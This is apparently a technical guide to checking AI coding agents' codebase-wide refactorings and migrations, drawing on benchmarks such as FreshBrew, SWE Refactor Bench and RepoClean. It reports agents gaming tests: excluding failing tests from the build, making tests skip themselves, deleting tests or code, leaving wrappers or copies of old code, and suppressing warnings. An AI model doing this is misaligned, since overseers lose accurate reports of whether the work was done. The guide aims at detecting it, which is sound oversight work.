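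Deleting the old method and rebuilding would expose the same ten calls, plus the six in generated code. The comparison is more useful when the old method has to stay, perhaps for outside customers who still use it, because forgotten calls then compile without error. It also works well for a plain rename. The two versions should then match line for line apart from comments, and any other difference is either an omission or an edit nobody asked for. When the change adds a parameter, the inserted values will differ almost everywhere, so the overseer should compare locations before text.

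If the agent used the tool itself, running the same tool again will only reproduce its omissions.

### How often the tools are wrong

Preconditions are hard to write because language features interact in many ways, and most tools check only some of the conditions they should. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 bugs that users reported between 2005 and 2024, with 89 in NetBeans, 73 in Eclipse and 64 in IntelliJ IDEA. In 185 cases the refactored program no longer compiled, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. Gheyi and colleagues confirmed each bug by compiling the program before and after the refactoring, and for each of the 41 that still compiled they supplied a test that passes before the refactoring and fails after it. Fourteen of the bugs involved renaming a method and 13 involved changing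 a method's signature, the refactorings a codebase-wide interface change is most likely to need.

These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many refactorings the users ran. The collection also merges similar reports, so a bug that thousands of people encountered may count only once. The split between 185 and 41 is a poor guide to how often a fault is silent, because users notice a compiler error immediately but may never notice that a program now behaves differently.

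Experiments that look for both kinds of fault find a larger share of silent ones than the user reports, where they were 18%. *Bugs in the Shadows* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that tested 29 refactoring implementations on automatically generated programs. That work found 57 bugs that broke compilation and 63 that changed behaviour, so just over half were silent. Large real programs trigger such faults too. Gheyi and colleagues report that an earlier team applied refactorings to five open-source Java projects and found 77 bugs in Eclipse.

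Python tools have less type information to work with. Oliveira and colleagues made 1,152 refactoring attempts with Rope, a Python refactoring library, on TextBlob, a language-processing project of about 3,000 lines. In 480 attempts (42%), the result contained new type errors. But 316 of those failures came from asking Rope to rename something to a Python reserved word, which few developers would try. Among the other 835 attempts, 164 (20%) introduced type errors, and Rope could not carry out another 196. The 20% probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use, because the new names were chosen at random from names already in the project, which makes clashes likely. The 480 failures came from 29 distinct bugs. In one, Rope renamed `__lt__`, the special method that Python calls to compare two objects with `<`, so the comparison failed when the program ran.

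A refactoring tool's result can also pass a type check and still change the program's behaviour. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) examined 217 of Rope's results in which the refactoring had succeeded and earlier checks had found nothing wrong. A Python developer with ten years' experience judged that 64 of them (29%) changed the program's behaviour. Of these, 52 came from Inline Method, which replaces calls to a method with the method's contents, and only four came from renaming a method or field. The 64 cases came from 13 distinct bugs, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of the 13 reports. The developer who judged the results saw only the changed lines, and all the code came from one small project, so the 29% may not apply elsewhere. The team also tried to reproduce the bugs in PyCharm, PyDev and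 VS Code, where those programs offered the same refactoring, and found no similar problems.

Refactoring tools also block valid changes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira, 2025) gives an example from an old version of Eclipse. Two classes contained the same method, and a developer wanted to move it into their shared parent class. Eclipse warned that the method would lose access to a second method it called, although the parent class already declared that second method. An agent blocked in this way may go back to editing by hand, so the overseer should look for refused refactorings in the session log.

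### A refactoring that compiles and changes the result

One of the Eclipse bugs involves Push Down Method, which moves a method from a class to one of its subclasses. Here is the same fault with names that suit the payment program:

```java
class Payment {
    int fee() { return 10; }
}

class CardPayment extends Payment {
    int fee() { return 20; }
    int baseFee() { return super.fee(); }   // the method to move
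}

class ForeignCardPayment extends CardPayment { }
```

1. Before the refactoring, a program calls `new ForeignCardPayment().baseFee()`. Java finds `baseFee` in `CardPayment`.
2. There, `super` refers to the parent of `CardPayment`, which is `Payment`. The result is 10.
3. The developer asks Eclipse to push `baseFee` down into `ForeignCardPayment`. Eclipse moves the method without altering its text.
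4. In its new position, `super` refers to the parent of `ForeignCardPayment`, which is `CardPayment`. The same call now returns 20.

Every name still resolves, so the compiler reports nothing. A correct tool would reject the move if it would make `super` call a different method.

Some of these faults are hard to see even when somebody points them out. In one IntelliJ IDEA bug, Extract Method moved a list lookup out of the `if` statement that guarded it, so the program crashed when the list was empty. IntelliJ's developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report.

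### Language models as judges of refactorings

A language model can compare the code before and after a refactoring and judge whether the behaviour is the same. Gheyi and colleagues (2026) tried this on their 226 bugs. For a silent bug, they counted an answer as correct only if the model also wrote a test that gave different results on the two versions. The table shows each model's first run.

| Model | Compilation failures detected, of 185 | Behaviour changes detected, of 41 |
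|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 144 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 176 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 185 | 40 |

The best of the smaller models in the early 2025 study, o3-mini-high, detected 84.3% of a different set of faulty refactorings. The newer scores may be somewhat inflated, because these bug reports are public and may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4's results also depended on its settings, and it detected only 58.5% of the behaviour changes when the randomness of its answers was set to zero.

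An overseer has little reason to use a model to check whether code compiles, since the compiler can do that. In one case, GPT-5.4 labeled a line valid in all five runs, but the compiler rejected it. The model is useful for finding changes in behavior that the compiler doesn't catch, where both false alarms and misses matter. All 226 examples were faulty, so Gheyi and colleagues measured false alarms separately on 50 correct refactorings. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected two of them and GPT-OSS-20B rejected seven.

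Even if a judge wrongly rejects only two in 50 correct refactorings, most of its alarms could be false, because most refactorings are probably correct. Suppose one refactoring in 100 changes the program's behaviour. A judge that catches 93% of the faults and wrongly rejects 4% of the correct refactorings would raise about five alarms per 100 refactorings, and four of them would be false. Asking for a test with each alarm makes the false ones easier to dismiss, because somebody can run the test on the code before and after the refactoring.

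The examples were also short, averaging 11 lines. When GPT-5.4 judged 44 refactorings in real Java projects from the changed lines alone, it answered "unknown" for 18 of them (41%). The missing evidence was usually in a caller or subclass elsewhere in the project. On the 217 Python results, GPT-OSS-20B found 91% of the behaviour changes, and 67% of its alarms matched the human expert's judgement. GPT-5.2 Thinking found all 64 behaviour changes but flagged 197 of the 217 results. Many of its other 133 alarms described possible problems in code that was not shown to the model or the expert. An overseer should therefore give the judging model access to the repository.

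### What agents do when they refactor

Agents refactor often, and not only when asked. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2025) studied 14,998 agent commits to open-source Java projects. In 26.1% of them, the commit message indicated refactoring and code analysis confirmed it. The other commits contained 36.6% of all individual refactorings. An overseer may therefore find unrelated renames mixed in with the requested change, which makes omissions harder to spot.

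The agents' refactorings resembled those of human developers. Changes to the signatures of classes, methods or fields made up 52.4% of the agents' refactorings and 54.9% of the humans'. Renaming a variable was the most common operation, at 7.6% for agents and 3.3% for humans. OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of the commits, so the results mostly describe one agent. Horikawa and colleagues measured the frequency, type and purpose of refactorings and their effect on code quality, but not whether the agents had changed every place they should have.

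RefactoringMiner could help an overseer review the agent's change. It compares the structure of the code before and after a commit and lists the refactorings it recognises, such as renames and moves. The overseer could use the list to separate these from the agent's other edits, then check each group with a suitable method.

### An agent that finds the names and an IDE that renames them

Renaming a concept is harder than renaming a method, because an IDE updates only the references to the selected element. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Apache Flink, a data-processing system, in which a developer replaced the concept "join hint" with "query hint". The developer renamed 24 classes, methods, fields and other elements, with 280 updates in 39 files, but deliberately left public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`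 alone.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed six of the 24 elements and reached four of the 39 files. Bellur and colleagues then gave Claude Code access to rename tools and tried it on ten other concept changes in Flink. On average, it found 27% of the required renames with 21% precision. These tools can rename an element properly, but the agent still has to choose the right elements.

Their own system, CoRenameAgent, divides the work between a developer, several agents and the IDE:

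1. The developer renames one element, and an agent infers a general pattern such as "join becomes query".
2. An agent suggests matching renames in the same file, and the developer accepts or rejects each one.
3. After a rejection, an agent adds an exception to the pattern, such as "leave public methods unchanged".
4. The IDE checks each accepted rename and updates all its references.
5. An agent follows program dependencies and searches for keywords to find more files, then repeats the process there.

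Bellur and colleagues call the pattern and its exceptions the Declared Scope. It resembles the written scope an overseer needs, but the system refines it during the work. In the Flink example, CoRenameAgent renamed 19 of the 24 elements.

For a larger test, they collected 157 concept changes from commits made after May 2025, with 1,573 renames in total.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
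| RENAS (static analysis and similar names) | 10% | 35.3% | 15.6% |
| OpenCode with Qwen3.6 | 25% | 71% | 37% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% | 41% |
| CoRenameAgent with o4-mini | 45% | 53% | 48.5% |

RENAS ran without errors on only 75 of the changes, so its row covers just those. CoRenameAgent had an advantage over Codex and OpenCode, which worked alone, because a simulated developer who knew the correct answers accepted or rejected each of its suggestions.

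CoRenameAgent has the best F1 but missed almost half of the renames, while Codex missed about a quarter. An overseer who wants a list of possible omissions might prefer Codex's suggestions, despite the many false ones. The IDE could then carry out those that a person approves. The reference answers are the developers' own commits, as in the studies of impact analysis, so some suggestions counted as false may be correct.

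In a test on part of the data, letting o4-mini explore other files raised its recall from 17% to 64% but cut its precision from 46% to 11%. Accepting or rejecting individual suggestions raised precision to only 20%. Turning the rejections into general exceptions raised precision to 47%, but recall fell to 56% because some exceptions were too broad. An overseer should read the exceptions the agent writes, since one bad exception can exclude many places that need the change.

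Bellur and colleagues report that CoRenameAgent's renames caused no compilation or behavioural errors. When GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model than today's, edited the code directly, between 45% and 92% of the files it modified failed to compile, depending on the project. Renaming through the IDE is clearly safer, but the 14 reported bugs in renaming methods are a good reason to build and test the program afterwards.

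### Agents compared with migration rules

Moving a project to a newer version of Java combines mechanical edits with problems that no rule anticipates, such as a library that doesn't support the new version. May, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *FreshBrew*, tested agents on 228 open-source projects that build on Java 8 but not on Java 17. A migration succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

1. The project compiles on the new version.
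2. All the original tests pass without modification.
3. Test coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, falls by no more than five percentage points.

The table shows the share of projects that passed each stage for Java 17.

| Method | Compiles | Tests also pass | Coverage also holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
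| Agent with DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The comparison with OpenRewrite is uneven. OpenRewrite could not build its internal model of the code for 69 projects, which counted as failures. On the other 159, its success rate was 10.1%. It ran one fixed recipe, while the agents could take up to 100 steps, search the web and respond to failed builds. May and colleagues point out that OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, not to finish a migration alone. The results show that rules alone rarely complete this kind of work, but not that an agent applies a known rule more reliably than a tool does. The experiment did not include an agent that could call OpenRewrite.

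The coverage condition ruled out many of the agents' apparent successes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 144 projects passed their tests, but about 25 of those failed on coverage. With OpenRewrite, no project that passed its tests failed on coverage. In a check of 50 attempts, coverage drops of more than five points always came from cheating, such as deleting tests or code that the agent couldn't fix. Some smaller drops did too, so the 52.3% may still include a few false successes.

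The individual cases show how an agent can get a successful build without finishing the migration. In one project, Gemini changed the build settings to exclude two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 altered a test so that it skipped itself on newer versions of Java. In a third, o3-mini accepted a passing build although the log contained an error from an important part of the program. The program had caught the error, so the test didn't fail, and only the drop in coverage exposed the problem.

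All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents would probably do better. Newer benchmarks measure somewhat different tasks. *CodeTaste* (2026) uses a score that combines preserved behaviour with similarity to the refactoring that human developers chose. Agents reached up to 70% when the instructions described the refactoring in detail, but less than 8% when they had to work out what to change. *JMigBench* (2026) tested the model Codestral on moving single functions from Java 8 to Java 11. The model handled one-to-one replacements well but had trouble with complex interfaces and multi-step changes. *SWE Atlas* (2026) defines success in refactoring more strictly. Agents must pass regression tests and meet a list of conditions that includes cleaning up leftover code.

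### Choosing between the tool and the agent

If one rule gives the correct edit at every reference, as in a plain rename, the team should use a refactoring tool. If each place needs its own decision, or the places are related only by a concept, an agent should propose the edits. If a change involves both kinds of work, the agent should decide what to change and call the tool for every edit that a rule can make. With any of these methods, the team should build and test the result, and check refactorings that move or inline code with extra care.

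The payment program needs both a refactoring tool and the agent's own edits. The agent can use the IDE to add the parameter and insert an undefined name, such as `CHOOSE_CURRENCY`, into all 376 direct and interface calls. The program then won't compile until every one of those names is replaced, so the build will catch any of these calls that the tool or the agent missed. The agent chooses the currency for each call from the surrounding code, then edits the template, the reflective calls and the configuration by hand. The build doesn't check whether the agent chose the right currency, so the overseer still needs the yen test.

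## Auditing whether the old code was replaced

The yen test is useful because the old program fails it. Many codebase-wide changes have no such test, because the program is supposed to behave exactly as before. Suppose the payment team also replaces Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, with the `java.time` classes that come with Java. Every refund, statement and ledger entry should stay the same. If the agent changes nothing and reports it has finished, all the tests will still pass.

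### Why tests of behaviour can't show replacement

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, prove that this problem affects every change that must preserve behaviour. They use "stack" for the language, framework, host platform or build tools that a program relies on. Let *A* be the original repository and *S* the repository that the agent delivers. Let *O*(*R*) be everything an outside observer can see of the program that repository *R* builds, such as its output, its web responses and the files it installs. The work is finished only if two conditions hold:

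- Migration condition: the new stack builds the delivered program, and the old stack is absent from *S* and from everything that goes into its build.
- Preservation condition: *O*(*S*) = *O*(*A*).

The proof takes four steps:

1. Each behavioural test compares something observable with what the original program does, so *A* passes every test in any suite *T*.
2. Suppose the agent hands the repository back untouched, so that *S* = *A*.
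3. Then *S* also passes every test in *T*, although the old stack is still there.
4. Step 1 holds for any *T*, so adding more tests doesn't help.

The proof doesn't apply to bug fixes, because at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it. It also doesn't apply to checks that examine the code itself. For example, the untouched payment program would fail a check that no file contains `org.joda.time`.

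### An audit, fixed tests and a search for counterexamples

Hong and colleagues built a benchmark around the two conditions, with 20 migrations of real open-source projects. One rewrites a C library in Rust, and another replaces the build tool Maven with Gradle. The agent gets the original repository, a description of the target, the tools for both stacks and between 6 and 30 hours. It has no internet access and never sees the checks. Afterwards, the evaluation takes only the source files, rebuilds the program and judges it in three stages:

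1. **Migration audit.** A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new source code and answers between five and ten questions about the migration. It must cite evidence for every failure. It answers each question three times and the majority counts. A single failed question rejects the submission.
2. **Fixed tests.** The new program must give the same results as the original on every check. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks, and one wrong result rejects the submission.
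3. **Counterexample search.** Six coding agents each get both versions and one hour to find a difference in behaviour. Five have an assigned area, such as the program's web addresses or its installed files, and the sixth can look anywhere. An agent can't just describe a difference. It must submit a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result must hold up in three repeat runs.

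A submission counts as accepted only if all six agents fail to break it.

The audit questions can also serve as a checklist for ordinary changes. The table lists the eight questions for cmark, a Markdown-processing library which agents had to rewrite from C to Rust, with a rough equivalent of each for the Joda-Time change.

| Question for the cmark migration | Equivalent for Joda-Time |
|---|---|
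| Has the C source left the build? | Has every source file stopped using Joda-Time? |
| Is the public `cmark.h` the only C header left? | Do old types remain only in interfaces that the scope exempts? |
| Does the build compile no C? | Does the build work without Joda-Time? |
| Is there really Rust code? | Does the code really use `java.time`? |
| Is the Rust code the actual implementation? | Does `java.time` do the calculations, with no old code behind it? |
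| Is the program free of prebuilt copies of the original? | Are the bundled library files free of Joda-Time? |
| Is the code free of special treatment for the evaluation? | Does the code behave the same outside the tests? |
| Does the default build use the new code? | Do ordinary users get the new code without setting an option? |

### Where the 520 runs stopped

Eight models at various effort settings made 520 attempts. Hong and colleagues ran the fixed tests even on submissions that had failed the audit, which makes it possible to compare the two:

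| | Passed every fixed test | Failed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged migrated | 88 | 252 | 340 |
| Judged not migrated | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| **Total** | **118** | **402** | **520** |

An overseer who relied on the fixed tests alone would have accepted 118 submissions. The audit rejected 30 of these, and the six agents found counterexamples to another 60. That left 28 accepted submissions, or 5.4% of all runs, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted submissions.

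Of the 340 submissions that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. In a move between two web frameworks, four models each failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same one. The original site's front page redirected visitors to an address ending in `/#/`, while the new one stayed at `/`, which would break existing bookmarks. Different models can evidently make the same mistake, so agreement between two agents' versions is weak evidence that either is right.

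The counterexamples were often more obscure. ChartMuseum, which stores software packages, chooses an upload handler by reading a field in the request. After one migration, an extra space in that field sent the upload to a different handler than before. In another project, the original code accepted a comma as the decimal mark in a time, but the new version treated the whole value as ordinary text. Someone writing tests in advance would be unlikely to think of either case.

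The stage at which submissions failed depended on the kind of migration:

| Kind of migration | Passed the audit | Of those, passed every fixed test | Of those, survived the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 63 of 78 | 34 of 63 | 6 of 34 |
| Host platform | 45 of 78 | 17 of 45 | 4 of 17 |
| Framework | 132 of 182 | 25 of 132 | 14 of 25 |
| Language | 100 of 182 | 12 of 100 | 4 of 12 |

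The search for counterexamples ruled out most of the build-tool migrations that had passed every fixed test. Framework migrations passed the search more often, but nine of those 14 came from one small file-upload server with 803 lines of code, so the difference may be due more to that program than to frameworks.

### Copies, wrappers and literal translations

Hong and colleagues describe four kinds of faulty submission that the audit has to tell apart:

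| Kind | What the agent delivered | Can fixed tests expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The old C code word for word, in a file with a new extension | No |
| Wrapper | A thin Rust layer that forwards each call to the original C | No |
| Half-finished rewrite | Some new functions, and others that still call the old code | Only if the new functions misbehave |
| Wrong rewrite | Entirely new code that behaves differently | Yes, if they cover the difference |

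Of the 30 submissions that passed every test but were rejected, five had a fifth kind of problem. All five were attempts to rewrite cmark in Rust. Of the eight audit questions, they failed only the one about whether the Rust code was the actual implementation. The agents had translated the C statement by statement, including its manual memory management, so the new program lacked the memory safety that is the main reason for moving to Rust.

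Hong and colleagues count these five among the runs that skipped the migration. That seems too harsh, because they built the program from Rust and left no C, so they met the migration condition as written. The overseer should therefore state in the scope whether a literal translation is acceptable.

Nine more of the 30 came from the small upload server. The 30 are therefore not a reliable measure of how often agents try to pass off old code as new, but they do confirm that an incomplete migration can get a perfect test score.

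### How reliable the auditors are

The audit depends on a language model's judgement, so Hong and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two software-engineering researchers who had not worked on the benchmark. The researchers judged 156 submissions from six tasks, using the same criteria and without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140 (89.7%). In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model had rejected a migration that the human considered genuine.

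The researchers agreed with 75 of the auditor's 77 approvals but only 65 of its 79 rejections, so an overseer can trust its approvals more than its rejections. Each researcher judged different tasks, so the results don't show how often two people would agree.

Asking each question three times noticeably affected the results. The three answers matched for 96.3% of the questions, but a submission had to pass every question, so occasional inconsistencies added up. Of the 340 submissions that passed, 35 had passed at least one question by two votes to one, so requiring unanimous answers would have reduced the number that passed to 305. Because the model was already too strict, this would probably have rejected more genuine migrations. However, repeating a question can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

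The auditor showed no sign of favouring submissions from its own model family. It passed 57.1% of submissions from GPT models and 72.5% of the others.

The six agents that searched for counterexamples varied much more. Two used Claude Opus 5 and broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 submissions. The other four used weaker models and each broke between 21.6% and 26.1%. The better Opus agent broke 49 submissions, more than the 42 broken by at least one of the four weaker agents. An overseer with a limited budget would probably do better with one strong agent than with several weak ones.

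The extra agents still helped, because in 11 of the 60 broken submissions only one of the six agents found a counterexample, and in four of those 11 it was one of the weaker agents. A stronger panel might well have broken some of the 28 accepted submissions, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that two programs behave identically.

### What newer models leave behind

The eight models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2. Claude Opus 5 did best, with five of 20 migrations accepted at its best setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a newer model with state-of-the-art results in software engineering, and current agents would probably complete more of these migrations.

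AI agents still seem to find it difficult to remove old code. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into the current versions, where it made at least one test file fail. Agents had to remove the obsolete code and get all the tests passing. GPT-6 Astra solved 23% of the 200 tasks, the best result of seven models, and deleted an average of 76.2% of the obsolete lines.

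On a subset of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the request to clean up old code with a general request to repair the program. GPT-6.1 Sol then deleted 37.2% of the obsolete lines, down from 69.5%, but still solved 15% of the tasks. Two other models also deleted far fewer lines. An overseer who wants the old code removed should ask for that explicitly, because an agent can pass the tests without removing it.

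Telling the agent which files contained old code raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the 40 tasks from 15% to 27.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved slightly fewer tasks with this help than without it. Evidently, an agent that knows the right file can't always tell which code in it is obsolete.

Agents often keep old code by adding a condition around it. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, found this pattern in 29.0% of the passing solutions they classified on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. In the payment program, it might look like this:

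```java
if (currency != null) {
    gateway.charge(amount, currency);
} else {
    gateway.charge(amount);   // the old call still runs
}
```

To find out how often tests overlook such code, Ebrahimi and colleagues added a check to 34 tasks in which the developers' own solution had deleted a substantial amount. The check failed if a particular piece of old code was still present in its function or class. Four models made 136 attempts, of which 86 passed the original tests. Only 57 of those also passed the new check, so a third had kept the old code. Some of these could still be valid, because a bug fix doesn't always require the deletion the developers chose, but keeping the old code is a failure in a migration whose scope requires removing it.

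*SWE Atlas* shows a similar gap in refactoring. Models would have passed 60–80% of the refactoring tasks on tests alone, but their pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower on the required conditions for code quality and cleanup. The *SWE Atlas* leaderboard describes a common failure in which an agent moves logic into a shared module but leaves the original in place. Claude Fable 5 has the highest refactoring score on the leaderboard, at 54.76%.

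### Searching for leftovers

For an ordinary change, the overseer can first list everything that belonged to the old code, including package names, class names, settings, build options and file names, and then search for each item. The list for Joda-Time would include `org.joda.time`, which also appears when a program loads one of the library's classes by name. The search should cover hidden and generated files. If a match stays, such as an entry in the release history, someone should record why.

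A search for the old code may find nothing because the search itself is wrong, so the overseer should first run it on the original code and confirm that it finds known uses. *CodeTaste* applies a stricter version of this test to its code-search rules. A rule for an old pattern must match the original code and find nothing in the developers' finished version. A rule for a new pattern must do the reverse. The benchmark averages 63 rules for old patterns and 18 for new ones per task, which gives some idea of how many separate patterns a large refactoring can remove or add.

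An overseer doesn't have a finished version to test the rules on, but can migrate one or two files by hand and test the rules on those. In the payment program, the search tool Semgrep can find one-argument calls with the pattern `(Gateway $G).charge($AMOUNT)`, which should match the original file but not the migrated one. A second pattern, with `$CURRENCY` as another argument, should match only the migrated file. This test catches rules that are too broad or contain a typing error, but a rule can pass and still miss old code written in a different style.

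**Dependencies and the build.** After Joda-Time is removed from the project's own list of libraries, the build tool may still fetch it because another library depends on it, and forgotten code that uses it will still compile. In a Maven project, `mvn dependency:tree` shows which library brings it in. The overseer should also look inside bundled library files, which a source search doesn't cover, and build the program from a clean copy on a machine without the old tools, since the build will fail if something still needs them.

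**Wrappers.** Some agents on *CodeTaste* created a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. The overseer can look for new functions that do little except call another function, and for conditions that choose between old and new code. Making the old code throw an error, as in the earlier test of the new `charge`, will show whether it still runs. Tools can find some leftover code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who uses knip to find dead code and jscpd to find duplicated code during routine refactoring. Duplicated code may be an original that the agent didn't delete. A tool for dead code won't flag a wrapper, though, because the program still uses it.

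**Suppressed warnings.** If the team marks the old `charge` as deprecated, the Java compiler can warn about each remaining call. An agent can silence the warning with `@SuppressWarnings("deprecation")` and leave the call in place. The overseer should list every suppression, skipped test and excluded file that the change adds, along with any code that catches an error and carries on. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a GitClear analysis of 623 million code changes, in which constructs that hide errors rose by 47% after 2023, though it doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

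Finally, the overseer can give a language model the old and new code and the audit questions, and ask for a file and line number with each answer. When the benchmark's auditor was wrong, it was usually too strict, so somebody should read the evidence for each failure before sending the work back.

A search for leftover code can't show whether the agent also deleted something it should have kept. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 removed a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone. Its own test passed, but an existing test failed because it called the missing method. An audit therefore needs both searches for old code and tests of what should remain.

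### Asking an agent for a counterexample

An overseer can adapt the counterexample search by giving a strong agent runnable copies of both versions and asking for a test that passes on the old one and fails on the new one. This should be a different agent from the one that made the change, and it should start without the first agent's conversation or explanation of the work. The median time to a counterexample in the benchmark was 17 minutes, so even a short search may be worthwhile.

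The agent also needs a list of intended differences. In the payment program, a ledger entry in yen is supposed to change, so it isn't a counterexample. Hong and colleagues similarly limit which differences count for each task, and for cmark they exclude differences in internal memory layout. They also reject tests that detect which version is running, because such a test could pass on one version and fail on the other without revealing any difference in behaviour.

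Assigning each agent a different area of the program helps them reach code that ordinary tests miss. In a payment program, one agent could run every scheduled job while another tries every configuration entry. Suppose the first agent runs the yearly refund job on both versions with test accounts, and the old program issues the refund but the new one stops with a `NoSuchMethodException` in `RefundJob.java`. The agent has found a place the change missed that the build could not detect, and a developer can rerun the same test after the repair.

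After replacing Joda-Time with `java.time`, an agent might test a payment with no date. Joda-Time can treat a missing value as the current time, whereas `java.time` generally throws an error. A search for old names would not find this difference because the old names are gone.

### Keeping the old code out

Wright warns that other developers can bring old uses back, so the team should turn its searches for leftover uses into a rule that runs on every proposed change and rejects new uses of the old code. The rule should be in place before the migration starts, with a list that exempts existing uses. Developers may remove entries from this list but not add them. Once the list is empty, the only remaining exceptions are those the scope allows.

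The overseer should test the rule by adding an old call and checking that the build rejects it. The agent must not be able to edit the rule or its exceptions, for the same reason that it must not edit the done conditions. Deleting the old `charge` lets the compiler block new direct calls, but the team still needs a rule for calls made through reflection, such as requiring a person to review any new use of `getMethod` in the payment code.

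## What regression tests can show

Searching for old code can't show that the program still works, so the overseer also runs the regression tests. If they all pass, the overseer has evidence only that the results the tests checked are still correct on the inputs they tried. The tests provide no evidence about change sites they don't reach, so the payment program could pass its whole suite with the 14 reflective and configuration sites still wrong.

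### How tests can pass when a site is wrong

| Why the tests pass | Example in the payment program | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No test runs the site | The yearly refund job has no test | Measure which sites the tests run |
| A test runs the site but doesn't check the result | A test makes a yen payment and checks only that no error occurs | Break the site on purpose and see whether a test fails |
| A mock replaces the code that matters | A stand-in gateway accepts any currency, or none | Run some tests through the real gateway |
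| The agent changed the test | The agent deleted a ledger check that had begun to fail | Run the original tests from a protected copy |
| The tests ran on another version | The agent edited a file after the last test run | Rebuild and test the exact version about to be merged |

**Coverage of sites.** The overseer should compare the coverage tool's record of which lines ran with the lines the agent altered and the sites that a search found but the agent left alone. The overall coverage percentage is of little use, because tests could run 90% of the program and none of the refund code. Suppose the agent has now altered 386 sites and the tests run 330 of them. The passing suite is no evidence about the other 56, so each needs a new test or someone to review it.

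Someone should also read each unchanged site that no test runs, even if the agent marked it "excluded". If a test runs the site, someone should still find out why the old code works there, since the agent may have kept a forwarding method. Configuration entries don't appear in a line-coverage report, so the overseer can put an invalid value in each one and see whether any test fails.

A mock is a stand-in for real code that returns prepared answers, so that a test can run without contacting a bank, for example. If the mock always returns "payment accepted", the test will pass even if the agent chose the wrong currency. The overseer can search the tests for mocks of every class in the change, then make sure at least one test of each class uses the real code.

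**A protected copy.** The ordinary tests need the same protection as the done conditions:

1. Before the work starts, save the tests, their data and the settings that choose which tests run, in a place where the agent can't write.
2. Run them on the old version and save the name and result of each test.
3. When the agent finishes, put the saved files into a fresh copy of the delivered version and run them.
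4. Compare the two lists by name. Treat a missing or newly skipped test as a failure until somebody explains it.

Tests that call `charge(amount)` directly won't compile after the change, so this works best for tests that use the program from outside, for example by sending it a web request. In a guide to large migrations, Anthropic (2026) recommends separating the two kinds and rewriting the outside-facing tests to run on both versions. Other agents then check that the rewriting hasn't weakened them. The finished tests should pass on the original code and fail on deliberately broken code.

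### Running only the tests a change can affect

A large suite can take hours, so teams often run only part of it after each edit. Regression test selection is the automatic choice of that part. An early example is Chianti, a tool for Java that researchers at Rutgers University and IBM described in 2004. It works in four steps:

1. Compare the old and new versions and divide the edit into small units, such as one deleted method or one changed method body.
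2. Take the call graph of each test on the old version.
3. Select a test if its graph contains a method that the edit changed or deleted, or a call that would now go to a different method.
4. For each selected test, use its call graph on the new version to list the units that could have affected it. If the test fails, a developer can start with those.

The last condition in the third step covers cases such as a new `charge` method in a subclass. No existing method has changed, but some existing calls now run different code.

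A selection of tests is safe if it includes every test whose result the change could alter. That depends on a complete record of what each test uses. Suppose the agent deletes the old `charge`. The table shows which tests a tool would select using a static call graph that lacks the reflective and alias links, and which it would select using a recording of the calls each test made.

| Test | How it reaches `charge` | Static graph | Recorded calls |
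|---|---|---|---|
| `CheckoutTest` | Directly | Selected | Selected |
| `RefundJobTest` | By reflection | Left out | Selected |
| `DebitImportTest` | Through the `debit` alias | Left out | Selected |
| `BatteryTest` | Not at all | Left out | Left out |

When the test selection tool uses the static graph, it leaves out the two tests that could expose sites the agent missed. Those sites are hard to find by analysis, which is why the agent missed them and the tool omits their tests.

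Recorded calls also miss some dependencies. If the agent later edits only the settings file that defines `debit`, no Java method has changed, so a tool that tracks only methods selects no tests. To catch the change, the tool would also have to record which files each test reads. Running only the selected tests is useful while the agent is working, but the overseer should run the whole suite on the final version.

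### Recording what the old program does

Where tests are missing, the old program can supply the expected results. To build a differential test for the payment program, the overseer can:

1. Collect inputs, such as past payments with personal details removed, every scheduled job and every configuration entry.
2. Run the old program on them from a saved copy of the database, and record its responses, ledger entries, emails and errors.
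3. Run the old program again from the same starting point. Anything that differs between these two runs, such as a time or a random identifier, would cause false alarms, so fix the clock or mask that field.
4. Run the new program from the same starting point and compare.
5. Check each difference against a written list of intended ones.

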